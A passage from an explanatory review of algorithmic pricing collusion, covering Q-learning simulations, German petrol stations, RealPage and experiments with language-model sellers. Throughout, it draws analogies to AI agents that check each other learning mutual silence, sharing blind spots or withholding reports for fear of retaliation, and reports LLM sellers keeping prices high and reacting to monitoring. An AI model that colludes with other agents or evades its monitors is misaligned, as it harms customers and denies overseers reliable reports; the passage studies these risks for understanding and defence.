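Collusion is slow to emerge because rewarding or punishing a rival is pointless while that rival sets most of its prices at random. In the two-price market, the most common collusive strategy was "win-stay, lose-shift", which means charging the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the last round and the low price otherwise. Two sellers can sustain this only once the chance of a random price is below about 29%, a level the simulation reached after 12,308 rounds. Both then had to try the high price at the same time by chance, perhaps more than once, before random pricing died out.

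In the end, both sellers used win-stay, lose-shift in 41% of sessions and permanent retaliation in 2.4%. In about 53% of sessions, their strategies weren't best responses to each other. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a good deal of the high pricing occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

Den Boer and colleagues also argue that forcing a seller to cut its price can be a misleading test for collusion. They construct a pair of strategies in which a cut by seller 1 leads to one round of low prices and then a return to high ones, which looks just like punishment. But seller 1 doesn't react when seller 2 cuts its price, so seller 2 could undercut forever and has failed to learn this. Anyone who forced a cut only on seller 1 would wrongly conclude that the two were colluding.

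This shows that a test should force each seller to deviate. It is weaker as an objection to the original results, because pairs this lopsided can't have been common in Calvano and colleagues' main setting. In the constructed example, seller 2 misses out on about 8% of the profit it could earn, whereas the average shortfall in their main setting was 0.2%.

Another objection concerns the choice of algorithm. Both sellers used the same learning rule with the same settings and price list, and they started in the same round. Their initial tables were also based on profit figures that a real firm wouldn't know. Den Boer and colleagues let one seller switch to Exp3, a standard learning rule that ignores the rival's prices. They scored the sellers on a scale like the profit gain, but based on total discounted profit. With δ at 0.9999, two Q-learners scored 0.49 each. When one seller switched to Exp3,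 it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner scored 0.26. A firm that cared about the distant future would therefore have little reason to choose Q-learning unless it knew that its rival had done so too.

In 2026 *Management Science* published a revised version of *Artificial Collusion*, which concludes that so much synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". The paper criticises Q-learning, not algorithmic collusion in general. In the earlier version, den Boer and colleagues say they believe developers could build algorithms that learn to collude and also perform well against other kinds of rival.

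### High prices by mistake

Sellers can also set high prices because they misunderstand their market, which economists call collusion by mistake. Klein describes a 2015 study by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt in which sellers estimated demand as if they had no competitors. This can lead them to underestimate how many customers they would lose by raising prices.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) simulates a market in which sellers can arrive at the monopoly price by looking only at their own prices and sales. Each seller's sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price, and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. Suppose the two prices happen to rise and fall together. When both rise by 1, each seller loses 1 unit of sales from its own increase and gains 0.4 units from its rival's. A seller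 that looks only at its own prices and sales therefore concludes that its sales are 2.5 − 0.6 × price. Its best price would then be 2.5/(2 × 0.6) = 2.08, the monopoly price.

Both sellers can reach a high price without responding to each other. Either could cut its price to 1.67 and earn about 7% more without being punished. But neither discovers this, because its rival's price has always moved with its own. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied a different learning rule that has the same problem. When demand isn't very noisy, the sellers test the same prices at the same time and so never learn that undercutting is profitable.

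Wu and Zeevi find that ignoring rivals does not reliably lead to high prices. In their model, sellers face noisy demand and vary their prices at random to learn about it. If these experiments fade away, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and monopoly levels, depending on chance. In their simulations, prices mostly settled above the competitive level when both sellers experimented on the same schedule, but clustered near it when one experimented much more than the other.

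If all the sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi proved this for sellers whose experiments are large enough, and in their simulations it also held for much smaller experiments. They describe the high prices as "failures to learn". They also show that sellers who take their rivals' prices into account earn more than those who don't, so firms have a reason to stop ignoring those prices. Other work from 2026 that they cite, by Baek, Farias and Wu, points to the same cause. It shows that prices can settle above the competitive level when sellers experiment only during an initial period and then rely on what they learned.

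Wu and Zeevi's result doesn't show whether steady experimentation would also end collusion that is sustained by rewards and punishments. The sellers in their model care only about profit in the current round, so they could never have sustained that kind of collusion.

Small details of the learning method can matter as much as the amount of experimentation. In *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, Han (2021) notes that changing a few lines of code can transform the outcome. Han replaced the Q-learners' tables with neural networks and let the sellers learn from past rounds drawn at random. Prices came close to the competitive level, and the sellers did not learn to punish each other. When they learned from the latest rounds instead, prices rose again, though not as far as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. In another version, the sellers remembered only rounds in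 which they had failed to earn more than their rival. Prices then reached high levels after much shorter runs, but again without a reward-punishment scheme.

### How well the collusion reading holds up

The best evidence against the view that the algorithms failed to learn comes from two controls. Prices fell sharply when the sellers could not remember past prices or gave no weight to future profits, and there is no obvious reason for this if the high prices were only mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) adds another test. In theory, colluding sellers should moderate their prices when demand is high, because undercutting is most tempting then. Q-learners did this, but only if they could remember past prices. Mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

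Learning algorithms have also adopted collusive strategies in more complex markets. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) describes the strategies they used when they had limited stock to sell.

The objection that the algorithms learn too slowly is harder to answer. Calvano and colleagues concede that if a round lasted a few minutes, the learning would take several years or more. They reply that profits start to rise long before the sellers' behavior settles, and that firms could train their algorithms in advance. But in their own experiment, most of what a seller learned with one rival was useless with the next. Den Boer and colleagues add that a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them.

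This makes Q-learning an unlikely threat in real shops, but the objection applies only to algorithms that learn from scratch. Sellers built on language models, for example, are already trained. The objection to identical algorithms is also weaker for AI agents that check each other, since one overseer may well run many copies of the same model and start them together.

Simple algorithms can learn to punish each other for undercutting, and this probably explains much of the high pricing in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. But the two-price results show that failed learning can also produce high prices in the same kind of market, and nobody has established how much it contributes when the algorithms choose among fifteen prices.

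### Different cures for an overseer

Failed learning could also produce mutual silence. In the earlier reporting example, an agent gains 1 by cutting a corner and 3 by reporting the other agent, and loses 10 when the other agent reports it. Suppose both agents cut corners during training and happen to try reporting in the same rounds. Each then gets 1 + 3 − 10 = −6 in those rounds and 1 in rounds when neither reports. An agent's own report always adds 3, but because the other agent reports in the same rounds, reporting appears to lower the agent's payoff by 7. Both agents therefore stop reporting, although neither would retaliate if the other started again.

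Better learning can solve this problem. If the agents try reporting in different rounds, each can find out that a report adds 3 whatever the other does. If they keep experimenting at the same time, the overseer would have to raise the reward above 10 before reporting looked worthwhile. The agents also need to keep experimenting, since those that stop too early may never correct the mistake. Another option is to show each agent what it would have earned by acting differently. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which pricing algorithms that learned this way ended up at competitive prices.

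None of this would help against a reward-punishment scheme, because the agents would already have learned that a report earns 3 now and brings retaliation later. More exploration could even make things worse. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain tended to be highest when the sellers explored extensively.

The overseer would instead have to remove something that punishment depends on. In the simulations, removing the sellers' memory or their concern for the future brought prices close to the competitive level. Pairing sellers with new partners had a large effect that soon wore off, so an overseer who relied on this would have to keep changing the pairs. Hiding the rival's choices helped least, reducing the profit gain by 9 to 18 points.

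To find out whether the agents have a pact or have learned poorly, the overseer can apply the forced-report test to each agent in turn, or retrain one agent against a frozen copy of the other to see whether it had overlooked a better strategy. If she mistakes a pact for poor learning and orders more training, she may make the agents' silence more stable.

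## Pricing software in real markets

Researchers studying a real market usually see only the prices, whereas in a simulation they know which algorithm each seller uses and can force it to cut its price. Assad, Clark and colleagues' *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the first large study of pricing software in a real market, covers petrol stations in Germany, where the software became widely available in 2017.

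### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. The office passes the prices on to apps and navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap petrol, but pricing software can use the same data to track the prices of a station's rivals. Assad and colleagues had the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

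The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), list four signs in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to changes in the crude oil price and in the local weather. For each sign, they used a statistical test to find the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They classed a station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two signs fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this criterion, and most of the sharp changes came in the summer of 2017. A new manager could also change a station's pricing habits, so some of these stations may not have adopted the software.

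Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because a good manager might both buy the software and earn higher profits for other reasons. The researchers needed an instrument, something that made a station more likely to adopt but had no other connection to its profits. They used the decisions of the brands' headquarters, which can offer stations subsidies and training for new technology. Headquarters decides for many stations at once, so its decision shouldn't depend on the manager or local conditions at any one of them. These decisions were not public either, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that seemed to have adopted. The instrument would fail if a brand changed its whole pricing policy when it introduced the software. As a check, Assad and colleagues' January 2021 draft used the quality of local broadband instead, because most of the software runs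 in the cloud. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

Adopting the software raised a station's margin, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, by about 15%. That alone doesn't show that competition weakened, because the software might have raised margins by predicting demand better. The researchers therefore compared stations with different numbers of competitors. In the 2021 draft, stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in their average margins, and their highest prices fell. In places with two stations, margins stayed the same when one station adopted the software and rose when both did.

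The most informative result in the study is the comparison between markets where one station adopted the software and markets where both did. If the software helped by predicting demand, the first station to adopt it should have gained even if its rival didn't adopt it. But if it helped by softening competition, both stations would have to use it, because a station that raises its price alone loses customers to the other.

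The estimated effect changed as the researchers revised the paper. In their first working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose 9% outside monopoly markets and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. By January 2021 their estimate for two-station markets was 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre. For the version accepted for publication, Clark and Ershov report the 15% given above, and almost 40% where every station in a market of two or three adopted. The researchers had also changed the signs they used to identify adopters, which reduced the share of stations they counted as adopters from about 30% to 20%. In every version, margins rose only when all the competing stations adopted.

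Two further findings suggest that the software learned to avoid price competition. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it, which fits the slow learning in simulations. Once both had adopted it, each station also became more likely to respond to a price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The method partly builds in the faster response, since responding faster to rivals was one of the signs of adoption, but it does not build in the difference between cuts and rises.

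Undercutting is less attractive when rivals react quickly. In the earlier example of two petrol stations, undercutting brought in an extra 10 because the rival took a day to react. If the rival's software reacts within an hour, the gain shrinks to about 0.4, and even an impatient station has little reason to try it. Similarly, an AI agent can retaliate sooner if it learns immediately that another agent has reported it.

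But an immediate response to a cut may be price matching rather than punishment. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that prices can rise without collusion when sellers use programs that react to each other's prices. If a station's program always matches its rival's price, the rival has little to gain from a cut, even though the program never retaliates by going lower. In their model, prices also rise when only one seller has the faster technology, but they did not in Germany. Price matching by both stations remains a possible explanation, and Clark and Ershov compare the stations' behaviour to punishment as well as to price matching.

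### Repricing on online marketplaces

Sellers on sites such as Amazon often use repricing tools, which automatically adjust a seller's price when competitors change theirs. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) found that these tools lowered prices at first. Firms that started using them cut their own prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

The companies that make the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to get competitors to follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these strategies eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. If both effects occurred in the same market, the price would end up less than 1% above where it started. However, Musolff's model suggests that the average price over a cycle of resets and undercutting would be the monopoly price. Such cycles were still fairly rare in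 the data.

The cycles look like those in Klein's simulations, but people designed these price rises and sold them as a feature, whereas Klein's algorithms arrived at theirs by trial and error. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested such features in a laboratory, where participants built pricing algorithms on a dashboard. Some dashboards displayed warnings about price wars, some included ready-made strategies and some offered advice from a language model. Most of these additions raised prices, because participants chose higher starting prices and more cooperative rules.

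Pricing software doesn't always hurt customers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, found that algorithms that choose both prices and advertising bids can settle on prices below the competitive level when comparing products takes shoppers a lot of effort. This is probably because sellers have lower costs when they stop outbidding each other for advertising. The study draws on nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Prices fell in categories where algorithmic pricing was common and shoppers considered few options.

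### People and algorithms in the same market

People can also collude tacitly, so high prices among algorithms are not necessarily worse than what people would have charged. Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) compared prices set by algorithms and by people in a laboratory experiment with 313 participants. Sixty simulated customers each bought one item from the cheapest seller if the price was no more than 4. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. Every participant played three games, each with different people.

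The algorithms were Q-learners trained against each other. For markets that included people, Werner picked the best performer from 10 million simulated runs for each market size and switched off its learning.

| Sellers | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person and one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people and one algorithm | 1.32 |
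| One person and two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the result resembles the German one. A single algorithm made no significant difference, but two algorithms charged almost the monopoly price. With three sellers, the algorithms' advantage disappeared as people gained experience. Three people averaged 1.57 in their first game and 2.40 in their third, when they no longer differed significantly from three algorithms.

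The selected algorithm had learned a version of the "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy from the two-price simulations. It charged 4 after a round in which everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1, and charged 1 otherwise. A person facing two such algorithms could exploit them by charging 3 whenever the algorithms were about to charge 4. This earns 180 in one round and 20 in the next, an average of 100, while cooperating earns 80 every round. Against a single algorithm, the same undercutting earns 105 on average, less than the 120 from cooperating. Werner estimates that 29% of people undercut in this way in their last game in both cases. When two people faced one algorithm, they also had to coordinate with each other, and most failed, which explains the very low price.

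These results apply to a simple market and a carefully chosen algorithm that every participant had to face. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could decide whether to use one. In the version where they handed over pricing completely, prices were higher at first but fell in later games. Participants kept overriding the algorithm or undercutting its prices, which discouraged others from using it. The experiment produced only limited evidence that algorithms encourage collusion when people can choose whether to use them.

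### What the price data leave open

Neither the German data nor the marketplace data include the software's code. German suppliers give little detail beyond saying that their programs use machine learning and that most customers let them run without human intervention. Economists therefore can't tell whether a program learned to avoid undercutting or a developer wrote that rule into it. The year's delay in Germany suggests learning, though a later software update could also explain it. Many repricing tools don't learn at all. Werner cites a survey by Calzolari and Hanspach in which only 27% of the tools available to marketplace sellers were claimed to be self-learning.

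The data also do not show which supplier each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Two competing stations may therefore have run the same program. In that case, the supplier could have coordinated their prices, deliberately or not, even if neither station's software had learned anything about its rival. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of the software to settle this.

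An overseer of AI agents has an easier task here because she can look up which model each agent runs on and what instructions it has, though not what the model learned in training.

### Landlords who share one program

In American rental housing, the shared supplier is known to be RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its programs used confidential data collected from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, to recommend rents to all of them. The department alleged that rules called "guardrails" tended to push rents above the competitive level, and that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices. Lawyers call such an arrangement hub-and-spoke because each landlord deals with the supplier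 at the centre and need not contact the others.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used data from 2005 to 2019 to estimate how such software affects rents. Buildings that used it charged lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries, which is consistent with software that responds better to demand. They then tested whether landlords with the same program seemed to maximise their own profits or their joint profits. Joint profit maximisation fitted the data better, and implied an extra $25 a month in rent on each of 4.2 million homes, or about $1.26 billion a year. But Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooled data can also change rents without coordination. A landlord who sees from rivals' leases that demand is strong may raise the rent purely for his own benefit.

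The courts have not answered the question either. RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, Fortune (2025) reported. A judge has since approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV. With limited exceptions, the software may no longer use rivals' confidential data to recommend a rent, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least a year old. Landlords must be free to reject the recommendations, and a monitor will check compliance for three years.

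Renters had sued separately. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million with RealPage and the landlords. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says the court has not decided who was right. Some cases continue, including one brought by Washington, D.C. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge there has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

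The court in *Gibson v. Cendyn* reached a different result over similar software for hotels. Hotels were free to ignore the recommended prices but usually followed them, and the court refused to find an unlawful agreement. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp thinks the decision was wrong.

Several AI checkers built on one model resemble landlords who use one pricing program. The model's blind spots can make all the checkers fail to report the same fault, even if they never communicate. A shared record of past reviews would resemble the landlords' pooled data, because each checker could see how lenient the others had been.

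The RealPage settlement restricts the pooling of data but lets competing landlords keep using the same program. A similar rule for AI agents that monitor each other would separate their records but let them share a model, so they would still have the same blind spots. The comparison is limited because the landlords profited from higher rents, while the agents may gain nothing from missing the same fault.

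### How strong the UK authority thinks the evidence is

*AI and collusion*, a March 2026 review by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, refers to "a few real-world, empirical studies", naming those by Assad and colleagues and by Musolff, and describes a field with "no overall consensus". *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on language models as sellers, makes a stronger claim, calling the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "now substantial".

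The two assessments are compatible, because software can raise prices without having learned to collude. The CMA distinguishes four ways software could help sellers coordinate. Sellers can agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two poster sellers on Amazon did in a case the CMA decided in 2016. They can share a supplier that pools their confidential information, as the CMA now suspects the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott of doing, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. They can each use software that reacts predictably to rivals, as the resetting tools do. Or their software can learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. The German petrol stations are the best candidate for the fourth, but the price data can't rule out a shared supplier or a rule that a developer wrote.

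## Language models as competing sellers

Unlike the Q-learners in the simulations, a large language model starts out trained on a vast amount of text, probably including textbooks on competition. A firm can give it a cost, a sales record and an instruction in plain English, and it will set a plausible price in the first round. The objection about slow learning is therefore much weaker. But the wording of the instruction can change the price, which is a new complication.

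### GPT-4 in the same market

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. The competitive price in that market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Two sellers, each run by its own GPT-4 agent, competed for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received its production cost, an upper limit on what customers would pay, and a record of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 rounds. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous round, since it had no other memory. The researchers did not tell it how demand worked or that its rival was a program, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

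The researchers had first tested five models as monopolists, and only GPT-4 reliably found the best price. It came close to that price within 100 rounds, while the Q-learners had needed hundreds of thousands to settle.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to make the user's long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. The first version added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

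Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the second, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the profit gain was about 55%. With the first, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents with the first version also knew that a lower price sells more, and said so in all 20 trials when asked, so the second version's hint about lower prices added no new information. The hint probably worked by drawing the agents' attention to undercutting.

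In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit gain was about 43%. The newer model still priced above the competitive level but earned less than GPT-4 had.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both versions on DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same effect of wording, but at lower prices. With the first version, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level, so the finding that both versions lead to high prices did not carry over to this model.

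Asking a language model whether it would collude does not protect against collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. They note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

### Plans to avoid a price war

The agents' written plans may help explain why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Such sentences were more common with the first version of the instructions, which also produced higher prices.

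Fish and colleagues tested whether an agent's written plan influences what it does. They returned a finished run to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs, about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's recorded insights each time, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

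The experiment shows that a plan to avoid a price war raises prices. It doesn't show how much of the high pricing comes from such plans, since fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars. The inserted sentences changed prices less for agents given the first version of the instructions, so Fish and colleagues suspect that this version made agents wary of price wars even when they didn't write about them.

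There is less evidence that the sellers actually punished each other. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a seller with the first version of the instructions charged only about 0.01 less in the next round, and a seller with the second charged about 0.002 less. The Q-learners responded far more strongly to a forced cut. If both language-model sellers charged 1.80 and one permanently cut its price to 1.60, a response this mild would leave that seller better off. These figures are averages and might hide harsher responses to large cuts, but the sellers may have been avoiding a price war that their rivals would not have started.

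An AI agent that checks another could make the same mistake and withhold a report because it expects retaliation, even if it has never experienced any.

### When sellers differ in patience or information

In the main GPT-4 experiment, both sellers had the same instructions and information. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested whether high prices survive when sellers differ in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025). They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same market and wrote each seller's discount factor δ into its instructions. They ran each comparison 10 times. Each run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

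Two sellers told to care only about the current round (δ = 0) charged the competitive price of 1.47. Two patient sellers (δ = 0.95) settled at 1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price. When a patient seller faced a short-sighted one, the average price was 1.62, 10% above the competitive price.

Differences in information had a slightly larger effect. When both sellers were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, the average price fell to 1.58, still a lift of 7%. In a typical run, the seller that could not see past prices held its price at 1.60. The other tried higher prices, got no response, and settled at 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

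Keppo and colleagues use a simple model to explain why information matters. Let C be the profit per round from colluding, N the competitive profit, D the profit from undercutting for one round, and ρ the chance that the rival notices. If detection leads to competitive prices forever, undercutting doesn't pay as long as

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

For the two petrol stations, D is 30, C is 20 and N is 10. If a station always notices when the other undercuts it, the required δ is 0.5, as before. If it notices half the time, the required δ rises to 0.67, and if it notices a quarter of the time, to 0.8. Agents that only sometimes find out that another has reported them would also need more patience to keep silent about each other.

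A rival that works differently can also disrupt high prices. Against a Q-learner that had finished training, the language model never reached a stable price, and the lower of the two prices ended only 2% above the competitive level. When the Q-learner kept learning, the lower price ended 8% above that level. A difference in size between two language models had almost no effect on the price. The large model and a version less than half its size settled at 1.78, though they took more than twice as long to settle as two large models did.

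Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as more sellers join, but this result depends on their benchmark, which is the competitive price for two sellers regardless of group size. The competitive price in this market falls as sellers join, so their comparison understates the gap between larger groups' prices and the competitive price for their size. The last column of the table uses the competitive price for the actual number of sellers, calculated from the market's demand formula.

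| Patient sellers | Price reached | Competitive price for that number | Reported lift | Lift over that competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly what a monopolist would, and four priced about as far above the competitive level as two did. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, and the figure reported for them is the lowest price any of them charged in the last round. Agreement did take longer with more sellers, averaging 195 rounds for two and 542 for four.

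The fragility also depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, in five runs each, two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, far above the monopoly price. Making one of them short-sighted lowered the average to 2.00, and hiding the rival's prices from one seller lowered it to 2.09. Customers gained a little from these differences but still paid more than a monopolist would charge. The sellers probably gained too, because 2.31 is so high that it drives customers away. If both sellers charged the average price in each case, the profit gain would be about 14% for the matched pair, 96% with one short-sighted seller and 83% with unequal information.

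### Markets with several models

Competing firms may well buy their software from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested this case with the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 rounds, and there were 20 runs for each of 11 model combinations. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows average results over the last 50 rounds for eight of the combinations.

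| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The profit gain for GPT was negative because the sellers' prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

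Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini to Claude or DeepSeek seemed to raise profits, while a market with one seller of each model was close to competitive. These differences between combinations are only suggestive, because most are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

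Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude sellers at 2.50. Both cut their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them, so prices tended to stay at the level they had reached by then. After that, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, the Gemini seller cut its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude sellers.

Sellers that charged slightly less profited from this. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept the market price high, charging 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. This small difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini.

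Such prices harm customers, but they don't fit the strict definition of collusion well. Sellers that rarely retaliate do little to deter rivals from undercutting them. The high prices seem to result more from high opening prices and a tendency not to change them later.

### What the sellers can see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines how the software around the model affects prices. In one set-up, which is close to the GPT-4 experiment, the model sets a price every round after reading the full record of past rounds, including its rival's prices. In the other, the model sees only a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds. It then assigns a probability to each possible price, and the software draws prices from those probabilities until the next update.

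The researchers tested both in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. Two sellers in the first set-up kept prices high, leaving customers with 15% of the total gains from trade. In the second, prices fell close to the competitive level and customers kept 95%. The first result comes from 5 runs of 300 rounds, and the second from 10 runs of 2,000 rounds for each of two versions.

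The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the researchers returned to the market of the GPT-4 experiment and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each change. They scored prices from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). Making the model choose probabilities instead of a price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the score, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and the complete second set-up, with updates every 50 rounds, scored 0.13. Runs varied widely, so these effects are rough estimates.

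The models' notes also changed. When a model had the full record and could see its rival's prices, 96 to 99% of its notes discussed the rival. When it had only a summary and the rival's prices were hidden, 3 to 6% did, and a model that doesn't consider its rival has no reason to factor in the risk of a price war.

Hiding prices from only one seller may not be enough to keep prices competitive. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, a seller with the full record faced one that could not see its rival's prices. The seller with the full record kept returning to a high price. The other learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable and followed, usually staying a little below, and it earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. The average price was 0.26, in a market where competitive prices lie below about 0.13 and the highest allowed price is 0.36. In a run where both sellers could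 see everything, the average was 0.356. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the results don't show how often this happens.

The study also bears on whether firms would want such software, which den Boer and colleagues had doubted for Q-learning. Against four standard learning algorithms, the second set-up earned 71 to 72% of the total profit over 2,000 rounds by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. Firms may therefore adopt language models because the models compete well, and high prices could follow once their rivals adopt them too. But one algorithm, which used its rival's prices to work out what each alternative price would have earned, earned 71% of the profit against a language model in the first set-up.

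### Sellers who can send messages

All these sellers could communicate only through prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers send each other messages. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $100 to a buyer and $80 to a seller, which put the competitive price at $90. In each round, the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price.

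The experiment used GPT-4.1 in 10 sessions with messages and 10 without. With messages, sellers asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. Another model also rated their private reasoning as showing more intent to coordinate. But the average trade price was only slightly higher with messages, at $90.52 compared with $87.71, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at about $451 compared with $613, though these estimates are also imprecise. If every trade had taken place at the average price, the sellers would have sold about 43 lots with messages and about 80 without. Selling one lot each per round at $90 would have earned them $1,500 in total. The messages seem to have helped sellers agree on high asking prices that buyers often refused to pay.

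Agrawal and colleagues then put the sellers under pressure. In one version, the chief executive warned them in a message that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades and would decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy margins. In another, an AI monitor read the sellers' messages, and the sellers were told in their instructions that they could lose their trading licence for colluding. If the monitor found strong evidence of collusion, the researchers limited all later messages to five characters.

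| Pressure on sellers | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $90.52 | $451 |
| Monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Demand for high margins | $96.26 | $378 |
| Both | $96.16 | $450 |

Monitoring lowered prices when it was the only pressure, but made almost no difference once the chief executive had demanded high margins. The researchers describe the demand as urgency, but it also changed the sellers' goal. The sellers learned from it that management scored them on price, and they got high prices without earning more in total. An overseer who rewards the wrong measure could cancel out the effect of monitoring in the same way.

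### Where the studies disagree

Showing sellers their rivals' past prices raised prices in both studies that tested this, and so did instructions that emphasised long-run profit or high margins. The studies agree less about which changes would lower prices.

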